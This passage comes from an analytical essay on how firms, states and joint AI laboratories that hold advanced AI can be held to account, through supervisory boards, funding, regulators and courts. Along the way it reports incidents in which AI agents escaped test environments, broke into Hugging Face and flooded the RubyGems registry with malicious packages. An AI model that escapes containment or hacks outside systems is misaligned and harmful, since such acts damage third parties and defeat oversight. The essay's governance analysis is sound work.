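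On 6 November the Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times AI agents had escaped from test environments and which of these incidents had happened in Europe. The known incidents included July's break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had filed reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

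Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* had already called the Commission's inquiries an investigation, but in November Virkkunen described investigations as a possible next step. By then the Commission had held its new powers for three months. Its main difficulty was finding out what had happened, and the size of the maximum fine did not make that any easier.

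Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Some of those cited by Punto Informatico think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Stan describes broader authority, under which the Commission can evaluate models before release. On the official's reading, the Commission gains authority over an unreleased model only after it has escaped, although a developer may run such a model internally for months before selling it.

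In the United States, most binding supervision comes from the states. According to National Law Review, the laws of California, New York and Illinois, among others, will probably keep setting the baseline for companies, because Congress has become much less likely to override them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. They must also send that office summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. California may therefore learn about a system before the Commission claims authority over it.

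New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Illinois requires audits, which can give a supervisor better evidence than a developer's own account. California's rules on automated decision-making, which also take effect in January 2027, apply to organizations that use AI to make decisions about people, including those that have never trained a model.

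The states' powers to punish are much weaker than their powers to monitor. California's attorney general can seek up to 1 million dollars for each violation, and New York's penalties rise to 3 million for repeat offences. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expected to keep about 117 billion dollars from its sale of shares in November 2026, more than 100,000 times California's maximum for a single violation. The fines would give a company that size little reason to comply. It would do so to avoid embarrassment or a court case, or because its staff think it right.

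The federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 Trump ordered one under which officials could examine frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it morally binding, but it imposes no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

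Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of its board receives the reports and must make sure the problems are fixed.

The accord at least supplies a standard. The signatories committed to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, so they have little ground to object when others hold them to that commitment.

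But the accord gives nobody outside the company a right to impose anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no auditor and the companies share no testing method. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board. If a board ignored them, the president could complain in public, but he could have done that without an accord. The signatories accepted that it might one day make sense to turn these steps into law. Until then, the accord mostly strengthens control within each firm, and its use to outsiders depends on how far they can trust the board.

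### Foundations, trusts and attorneys general

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a supervisor in their corporate structure. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit ran the company directly when they dismissed Altman in 2023. Since a reorganization in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a separate public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the shares. More important, it can appoint and remove all the company's directors, and its safety and security committee can halt the release of a model.

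These are strong powers, but after the reorganization the boards of the Foundation and the company had nearly the same members. Directors who sit on both boards are judging their own work, which makes the Foundation hardly a separate organization. Delaware's attorney general therefore required, as a condition, that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, would have no seat on the company's board. Two independent directors can ask awkward questions and demand documents, but they cannot outvote the rest.

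Attorneys general oversee charities on the public's behalf, so those of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, reviewed the reorganization. Both agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance. Either attorney general could go to court if OpenAI broke its commitments.

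These officials supervise OpenAI from outside, which is hard for Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board. The officials' mandate covers only whether OpenAI keeps to its charitable purpose and its commitments. They can read bylaws and minutes, but neither office was set up to test a model. Whether a release is safe enough to serve the mission is a technical judgment, for which they would probably have to rely on OpenAI's own committee or hired experts.

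Anthropic's supervisor is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special share. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described the original plan, in which the trustees would at first elect one of five directors and eventually three. By October 2026 they could fill four of seven seats. They can also remove the directors they have chosen. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. They would have to find directors willing to do it.

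The Trust had four of the board's seven seats, but one was vacant when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Two of the shareholders' directors were Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Because the chief executive had the casting vote in a tie, the Trust's directors could not have dismissed him while the seat was empty without winning over one of the others.

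According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the terms of the share sale give Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Outsiders have trouble checking how secure the trustees are, because the agreement that governs the Trust was not public in October, and loops could only presume that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also calls the Trust opaque, but adds that it can block some company decisions.

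The Trust's control has weakened one ordinary safeguard, the independent nominating committee. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and need not have such a committee. KSL reports that the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

The trustees also elect their own successors, for one-year terms. The company's directors must weigh the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, but those people have no say in choosing the trustees and cannot remove them. To hold Amodei to account, the trustees would have to replace directors, persuade the new ones to dismiss him, and sustain the dismissal against co-founders who control most of the other votes. OpenAI's directors could not sustain Altman's dismissal in 2023, even though no founder there had votes to use against them.

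### States and their supervisors

Government agencies that use AI usually answer to a domestic legislature, which creates them, defines their powers and can summon the people in charge. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath, and the government resigned in January 2021, a month after the committee published its findings. The committee had a mandate and could compel testimony, and the government needed parliament's confidence to stay in office. But the committee acted years after the authorities had begun to ruin families.

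A national AI project would be harder to supervise because much of it would be secret. A few members of the US Congress receive classified briefings, but they cannot repeat what they hear, and they have to know enough to ask the right questions. Inspectors general, who investigate departments from within and report to Congress, could do more of the detailed work. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled this unlawful but did not reinstate them. The Democrats who take over congressional committees in January 2027 plan to investigate AI, though mainly the companies. None of these supervisors has a duty to people abroad.

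International organizations supervise mainly weak states, because powerful states do not need their help and so do not have to accept their terms. Grant and Keohane observe that states typically accept extensive supervision only when they are in great difficulty, such as when they need an IMF loan, and that even then they often evade the organization's demands. Iraq, for example, expelled the UN's weapons inspectors in 1998 even though it had lost a war and was under sanctions.

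Grant and Keohane treat the WTO as the major exception. Its members, including the most powerful, agreed in advance to rules on trade, a procedure for judging whether a member had broken them, and sanctions for members that don't comply. The rulings bind states, which often have to change their own laws to comply. If a state refuses, the WTO can authorize the injured state to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs.

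*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) illustrates the reach of the WTO's authority. It reports that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures, and even avoided discussing them, for fear of conflicting with WTO rules.

The exception has since weakened. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped hearing cases in December 2019, so a state that loses a dispute can now stall the ruling by appealing to a body with no judges. Powerful states accepted supervision because they expected to gain from a system that bound everyone, and the United States disabled part of it when it no longer expected to gain.

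No such arrangement covers AI. Trade rules may apply to some AI products, but states can invoke an exception for their essential security interests, and the EU's AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would check whether each state regulates its frontier developers adequately. Only states it approved could import the most advanced chips. He also describes how auditors could monitor data centres without reading anyone's work, by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an unreported training run.

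The proposal would give an outside supervisor information and a sanction, the threat of losing access to chips. But that threat is weakest against the United States, because its own companies design most of the chips and the scheme would build on its export controls. China is the next hardest case, since it is trying to make its own. The proposal would therefore be most effective at supervising the states least likely to build the most powerful systems.

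### A joint AI project and its board

Suppose several states set up a joint laboratory to develop advanced AI. Its charter defines its purpose, and each member state appoints a representative to a governing board. The board chooses the director, places its own inspectors in the laboratory, and reviews each major project when it ends. If the director has trained a system that the charter forbids, the board can narrow the laboratory's work or dismiss the director. Requiring the board's approval before each training run would restrain the laboratory further, though Grant and Keohane would class that as a check rather than as accountability.

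The board of an international body that held advanced AI could supervise that body more closely than anyone now supervises a firm or government that holds such AI. The Commission has to ask OpenAI what its agents have been doing, whereas the board could send an inspector to read the logs. The members could also specify in the charter whether the board's authority extends to models still in testing, so nobody would need to argue about it later. And since the members would have different interests, a use of the system that suited one government would probably alarm another, which could object on the board.

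Outsiders would also gain an indirect way to influence the laboratory. In the 1980s environmentalists pressured the World Bank over its dam loans by working through political institutions in their own countries. Campaigners who thought the laboratory was endangering people could likewise lobby a member state's parliament, and that state's representative could raise the matter on the board. This works only as well as the member states' democracies do, and it helps people in non-member states only if someone in a member state takes up their cause.

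Grant and Keohane write that people judge multilateral organizations by several standards at once: whether they serve their members, serve their founding purposes, and meet changing ideas of benefit and harm. Grant and Keohane see this as a constraint, but it could also give a director some freedom, since one who disappoints a member by one standard can usually appeal to another.

The case for the joint laboratory assumes that its members would be able and willing to restrain it. At the start they would be, because it would be spending their money, their own firms and institutes would still employ people able to check its claims, and a year's suspension would do them little harm. Success would change that. A laboratory that sold its services could do without contributions. If it overtook every national laboratory, or had a monopoly from the outset, the members would also gradually lose the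 specialists who can tell a candid report from a misleading one. Once hospitals, banks and armies relied on its systems, switching them off would harm the members more than the director. The board would therefore have less and less reason to use its powers, even though it would keep all of them under the charter.

States could always fall back on physical control, because the laboratory's staff and computers would be in some country whose police could enter the building. That threat might deter a director who was tempted to ignore the board. But a seizure would be coercion by the host country rather than a judgment by the board, and it would leave the host with the laboratory. The other members would then have to worry about one powerful state in place of a joint institution.

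Unequal influence would be a problem even without a seizure. The World Bank answers mainly to its most powerful members, and a joint AI project would probably do the same, because the states that supplied most of the money, chips and researchers would expect most of the votes. In the US-led partnership that Belfield favours, a director could carry on without the confidence of a small member such as Luxembourg, but would be in trouble without that of the United States. Supervision would then be strong, but it would mostly make the laboratory do what the United States wanted, and no outside body supervises that kind of power.

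Admitting more states would not necessarily reduce the influence of powerful ones. Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off between wide participation and strict commitments, citing the 2015 Paris climate agreement, which negotiators weakened so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. They were writing about bodies that would govern AI, but a body that built AI would face the same pressure, because a powerful state could ask for a weaker board as a condition of joining. They also warn that outside interests may find a single central body easier to capture, since they have only one institution to lobby. They concede that scattered institutions favour the powerful too, because only the powerful can send people to every meeting.

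The remedies they mention for institutions that fail to adapt include periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, which end an agreement unless the parties renew it. A sunset clause would suit a joint AI project for a different reason, since the laboratory would need its members' consent again every few years, however rich it had become. Small members would gain most if renewal had to be unanimous, but any one of them could then refuse to renew until the others met its demands. The clause would work only if the members were prepared to let the laboratory close, which would be hardest if it were the only one of its kind.

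## Fiscal accountability: funders over the funded

Grant and Keohane define fiscal accountability as funding agencies' power to demand reports from the organizations they fund and ultimately penalize them. A funder can act alone by withholding money, whereas the members of a supervisory board have to agree before they can discipline anyone. An organization that cannot replace the money has to answer the funder's questions, even if the funder does not appoint its leaders.

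Grant and Keohane consider fiscal accountability fundamental to Parliament's rise in seventeenth-century England. English kings paid for ordinary government largely from their own revenues and went to Parliament for extra taxes, mostly for wars. In 1624 Parliament gave James I money for an expected war with Spain. It specified what he could spend the money on and put treasurers who answered to the House of Commons in charge of it.

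Charles I escaped this control for a while. He dissolved Parliament in 1629 and governed without it for eleven years, raising money partly by extending ship money, a levy on coastal towns for the navy, to the whole country. War with the Scots cost more than he could raise this way, so he had to call Parliament in 1640, and it outlawed ship money the next year. In 1685 Parliament granted James II a generous income for life, and within months he stopped meeting with Parliament. After he lost the throne, Parliament granted much of the royal revenue for only a few years at a time, and it has met every year since 1689. It also appointed its own commissioners to examine the accounts.

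Strictly speaking, refusing a new tax is a check, because it comes before the spending. It becomes accountability when Parliament examines how the king used the last grant before voting on the next one.

A funder pays for a purpose and may ask whether the money served it, while a customer pays for a product and has no claim on how the seller spends the money. Someone who cancels a chatbot subscription is exercising market accountability, in which neither the customer nor the company has to explain itself to the other. Government contracts can combine the two relationships, because a ministry may buy a finished product and pay for the development of a new one under the same agreement.

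### An appropriation from request to report

The US Constitution lets the executive spend only what Congress has appropriated. Each year the Defense Department therefore sends Congress a request that lists its programmes, their cost and what it expects from them. Committees question officials, in closed session if a programme is secret, and the two chambers agree on how much to provide and on what conditions. Officials then spend the money, report back to Congress and request more.

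Total Information Awareness, a forerunner of today's AI surveillance systems, went through this cycle in 2003. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing software to search records of purchases, travel and communications for patterns that might reveal terrorists. In February, Congress was worried about Americans' privacy and wrote into that year's spending law that the money would stop unless, within 90 days, the administration explained the programme's purpose, cost and effect on privacy, or the president certified that stopping it would endanger national security. DARPA delivered its report in May and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness. Legislators were not persuaded, and the spending law for 2004 closed the office that ran it.

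Congress had a recognized right to judge the programme, and DARPA could not replace the money by finding another customer. But the same law let agencies keep some of the tools for foreign intelligence, under a classified annex, so the public could not tell how much of the programme continued.

Legislators can attach other conditions to funding for military or intelligence AI. They can forbid spending on a particular use, withhold part of the money until a test result arrives, or require notice before officials move it to another programme. For example, Congress could refuse to fund a weapon that selects its own targets until independent testers had reported its error rate. That condition would be a check. If officials ignored it, Congress could cut their budget the following year, which would be accountability.

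Funders also have less control over officials whose money lasts longer, because those officials have less to fear from next year's hearing. Defense research money normally has to be committed within two years, but in July 2025 Congress gave the military's Cyber Command 250 million dollars to expand its AI work and made the money available until September 2029.

Congress also has trouble finding out where money went. The Defense Department failed every full audit from the first, in 2018, to 2025. Legislators hesitate to cut a programme if they think the country's security depends on it or if it employs their constituents. The threat of a cut is probably most credible against a programme like DARPA's, which was still experimental and had few defenders.

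### Withheld dues and a joint AI project

Grant and Keohane's example of fiscal accountability is states withholding their UN dues, as the United States has most prominently done. In 1985 Congress ordered a cut in the US share of the budget, from 25 to 20 percent, unless the UN gave states votes on budgetary matters in proportion to their payments. The General Assembly kept one vote per state, but in December 1986 it agreed that the committee reviewing the budget should decide by consensus, which let a large contributor block agreement. In 1999 Congress offered to pay 926 million dollars of arrears in return for reforms and lower US dues. The Assembly lowered the US share to 22 percent the next year.

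Withholding dues worked for the United States, but it fits Grant and Keohane's definition of accountability poorly. The UN Charter obliges members to pay what the Assembly assigns them, so a state that withholds its dues breaks a rule to enforce its own view of how the UN should behave. Some US complaints, such as those about waste, appealed to standards that other members shared, but the demand for a smaller bill was bargaining. Withholding also hurt states that had done nothing wrong, because the UN, short of cash, was late in reimbursing countries that had supplied peacekeeping troops.

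A contributor to a joint AI project could do more damage, more quickly, by withdrawing. The states behind the planned European laboratory are considering contributing processor time, which a state could cut off in the middle of a training run. The other members might be unable to buy a replacement soon because advanced chips are scarce. If one state supplied most of the computing, the laboratory's director would have to consult that state first, even if every member had an equal vote on the board, and only that state could effectively hold the laboratory to account.

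Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, by a founding member of the Board, reports that Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds it. The author says this has not compromised the Board's independence, but considers it a vulnerability and recommends an industry-wide fund.

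For a joint laboratory, the equivalent would be a cap on any one state's share, or contributions paid years in advance. A cap spreads the power to withhold among more states, while advance payment removes it entirely. It might be better to cap each share, renew contributions every few years and let members suspend them only jointly, for reasons listed in the charter. A suspension would then be based on a standard every member had accepted, unlike the US withholding of UN dues.

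### Public money and AI firms

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that depended on donors. Elon Musk, its largest early donor, stopped giving after a quarrel over who should control it. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. The leading AI firms now rely on investment and sales, and public money is a small part of their income.

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in 2026 shows how little a government can achieve through funding alone. In July 2025 the department's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to 200 million dollars, to integrate AI across the department. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but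 kept these two.

According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum on 24 February. If it did not agree to his terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The government then took four measures.

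| Date in 2026 | Measure | Court ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for some to phase it out | California district court ruled it unlawful on 27 August |
| 27 February | Hegseth barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic | California district court ruled it unlawful on 27 August |
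| 3 March | Hegseth excluded Anthropic from procurements for national security systems, under a 2010 statute | California district court ruled it unlawful on 27 August |
| 3 March | Hegseth excluded Anthropic from the department's supply chain, under a 2018 statute | Federal appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September, by two votes to one |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the measures before her, and she later made her injunction permanent. The Washington court refused on 8 April to suspend the fourth. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government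 opposed this on 18 November, according to Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

Each side described the dispute as one over who controls the military's tools. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He also said Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the department, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

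Amodei replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic said it could not see, change or switch off a model once the department had deployed it. The government offered no contrary evidence in Lin's court, but argued that a future version might contain hidden changes.

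### Funder, customer or sovereign

The department's decision to drop Claude looks most like a customer leaving a supplier. The department had used Claude since 2024 under terms that included the two restrictions, and three days before the ban Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". Nobody accused Anthropic of misspending the money or delivering less than it had promised. The department had changed its requirement, and Hegseth made the new one standard for its AI contracts on 9 January 2026. Lin and Anthropic both accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

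One could still call it fiscal accountability. The department was paying to use AI across the military, and it may have concluded that the restrictions defeated that purpose. It could also point to a widely recognized standard, that elected governments, not their suppliers, decide how to use force. But Anthropic had never agreed to supply Claude for every lawful use. Funders also usually ask a recipient for an account before judging it, and here the department's only written analysis of the risk, Michael's memorandum, came three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced the penalties.

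The order to contractors went well beyond a funder's power, because it cut off other people's money. Anthropic feared that the full set of restrictions would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of its own agreement. Lin found that the government had used "sovereign power, not contractual power" and had punished the company for criticizing it in public, so on her findings the order was coercion. The government could justify the order as punishment for endangering soldiers only if Anthropic had broken a recognized standard, and Lin found no such standard.

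The exclusion that survived is harder to classify. The 2018 statute covers risks from "any person", whereas the 2010 one refers to an adversary. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that Claude's training might constrain operations even if Anthropic could not access the model after delivery. The majority also attributed the exclusion to the refused contract term, not to Anthropic's public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

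On the majority's reading, the department did not have to show that Anthropic had done anything wrong. That makes the exclusion a precaution, closer to a check than a penalty, although it can cost a supplier as much. In its rehearing request, Anthropic objected that the ruling exposes US firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

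None of this made Anthropic drop its two restrictions. Its share sale in November 2026 raised at least 400 times the maximum value of the agreement. The government still wanted the company's products. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported in May that officials were defending the designation in court while working out how to adopt Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, to counter cyber threats.

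Anthropic could not hold the department to account either, because it could not see how the military used Claude and its main sanction was to stop supplying the model. Congress has better means, since it could forbid the department to spend any money on AI for mass surveillance of Americans, as it restricted Total Information Awareness in 2003. Officials would then have to answer to the legislature that funds them, and the limit would apply to every supplier's model, whatever the company's terms of use.

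### When an AI holder pays its own way

A funder's control over a recipient, including a government, weakens as the recipient finds other money. In 1984 Congress cut off military aid to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Reagan administration officials then sold arms to Iran and gave the Contras some of the proceeds. An intelligence agency could similarly finance secret work by selling access to its AI models. US law generally requires officials to pay money they receive into the Treasury, but the officials who sold the arms kept the proceeds out of it.

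Outside funders can hold a state to account only if it needs their support. Grant and Keohane name North Korea and Myanmar as self-financing autocracies that are very hard to hold to account. Rich democracies do not need foreign subsidies either, so only their own legislatures can use fiscal accountability against them. A joint laboratory would escape it by earning its own income. If the licences for the European laboratory's models let it charge enough to cover its costs, its members will have given up their power to cut its budget.

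## Legal accountability: courts over officials, firms and agencies

An AI holder must obey the law even if it doesn't depend on anyone else for money. Legal accountability, as Grant and Keohane define it, requires power-wielders to follow formal rules and to justify their conduct under those rules in a court or similar tribunal. Legislatures and treaties set the rules, and judges apply them.

A court can penalize a director only for breaking the law, whereas a governing board can dismiss one for a lawful but foolish decision. If no law forbids training a model that a company's own engineers consider reckless, a court cannot penalize the company for doing it. But many laws require people to take "reasonable" care, and a jury that decides whether a company did so is partly judging whether it acted wisely. The jury can usually do this only after someone has suffered harm and sued.

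Citizens can take part in legal accountability themselves where they can sue. Civil society groups and private citizens in the Netherlands sued the state over SyRI, a system that combined government records to predict who might commit fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had refused to disclose how the system scored people, and the court counted this against it because nobody could verify that the scoring was fair.

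### What a claimant has to prove

Most US lawsuits over harm from AI rely on negligence. According to Keith (2026), in *Panel*, a claimant generally has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognizes. If a court accepts that an AI system is a product, the claimant can instead try to prove that it was defective or came with inadequate warnings. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official on the panel Keith covered, said that lawyers would pursue the company rather than the model.

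Companies have tried to deny responsibility for what their systems produce. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

Each of the other elements can defeat a claim. In May 2026 hundreds of malicious packages flooded RubyGems, a registry where programmers share code, and it had to stop accepting new users for a time. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers traced the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI said it was investigating. If RubyGems sued, it would first have to prove whose agents they were, and the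 best evidence would be in OpenAI's logs. It would also have to show what precautions a careful developer would have taken. Even then, American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases.

In the United States, a claimant whose complaint survives the defendant's first attempt to have it dismissed can usually demand internal documents and question employees under oath. Few other countries give claimants this much access. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court may also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

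### An investigation, a trial and a settlement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies. By 15 October it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC asked for records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency planned to seek testimony from top executives and to send demands to other AI companies later. In mid-October the FTC was still collecting evidence and had not taken either company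 to court.

To win a case, the FTC would have to prove an unfair or deceptive practice. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. That test is awkward for agents that escaped during training and attacked other organizations, most of which were not the developer's customers. Deception may be easier to prove if internal records show that a company's public statements about safety were misleading. For a first offence, the FTC can usually obtain only an order requiring the company to change its conduct. Each violation of that order can cost the company more than 50,000 dollars.

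The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in real hacks. He also sits on Trump's AI task force, which is supposed to keep America ahead, so he may have to decide whether to sue companies whose progress he is helping to promote. State officials can act without him, and eight state attorneys general, by Engadget's count, sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the day before the subpoenas became public.

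Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI has gone further than the FTC's inquiry. Musk, who gave OpenAI about 38 million dollars when it was a nonprofit, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a commercial business. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

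Even so, the suit forced out information that no other mechanism had obtained. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, testified that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. OpenAI's public summary of the affair contained nothing comparable. But a billionaire who also owned a competing AI company paid for the litigation, and a donor of modest means would have had to rely on the attorneys general.

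In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots with invented personalities, and Google, which had close ties to the company. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after months of conversations with one of the chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the judge ruled that the app could count as a product because the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

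Garcia could quote her son's conversations, but Character.AI held the records of how it had designed and tested the chatbot. She would also have had to persuade a jury that the design caused his death, which is difficult because courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, for which others are not liable. In January 2026 Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with the companies on undisclosed terms. The families avoided the risk of losing and getting nothing, but no jury ruled on causation and the public did not see most of the evidence. Later claimants can cite the ruling that the app may be a product.

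### The CLAIM Act draft

On 7 October 2026, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to National Law Review, it would create a federal right to sue a developer whose AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person had committed it. Claimants could still sue under state law.

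The draft addresses a gap in the law on intentional wrongs. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's records while trying to complete an unrelated task. US hacking law applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. The agent is not a person, and the developer did not intend the break-in. Under the draft, a court would ask whether a person who did the same thing would have broken the law. If so, the hospital could recover from the developer without proving that anyone there intended the break-in, and perhaps without proving carelessness. The hospital would still have to prove which company's agent broke in and what loss resulted.

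Two Senate bills take different approaches to liability for AI. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, would keep a fault requirement. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. The bill would also add criminal liability, and Murphy said executives could go to prison. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would classify AI systems as products. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* notes that claimants could ask a court to infer a defect from circumstantial evidence, which would help those who cannot see inside a model.

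Contracts can defeat any of these rules unless the law prevents it. Dickinson Wright quotes one large AI provider's terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes by the provider's system. The model bill described in the Future of Life Institute's *product liability model bill one pager* (2026) would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. It would also bar the defence that a model acted on its own, and let courts divide liability by each party's contribution to the harm.

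Dividing liability matters because the developer is not always the party most at fault. Members of Keith's panel mentioned users who deliberately direct an agent to commit a crime and open-source models that several people have modified. The Institute for Law & AI told US senators that existing law would not deter malicious misuse enough and might penalize the wrong actors. A rule that made the developer pay for all harm would give users less reason to avoid causing it, and might lead developers to stop publishing models that others could modify.

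Congress is unlikely to pass the CLAIM Act soon. Democrats will hold at least 56 Senate seats in January 2027, but most bills need 60 votes, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts doubt that US law covers rogue agents. Trump therefore has some reason to sign a bill that would make such lawsuits workable, but it is uncertain that he would, according to National Law Review.

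### Governments in court

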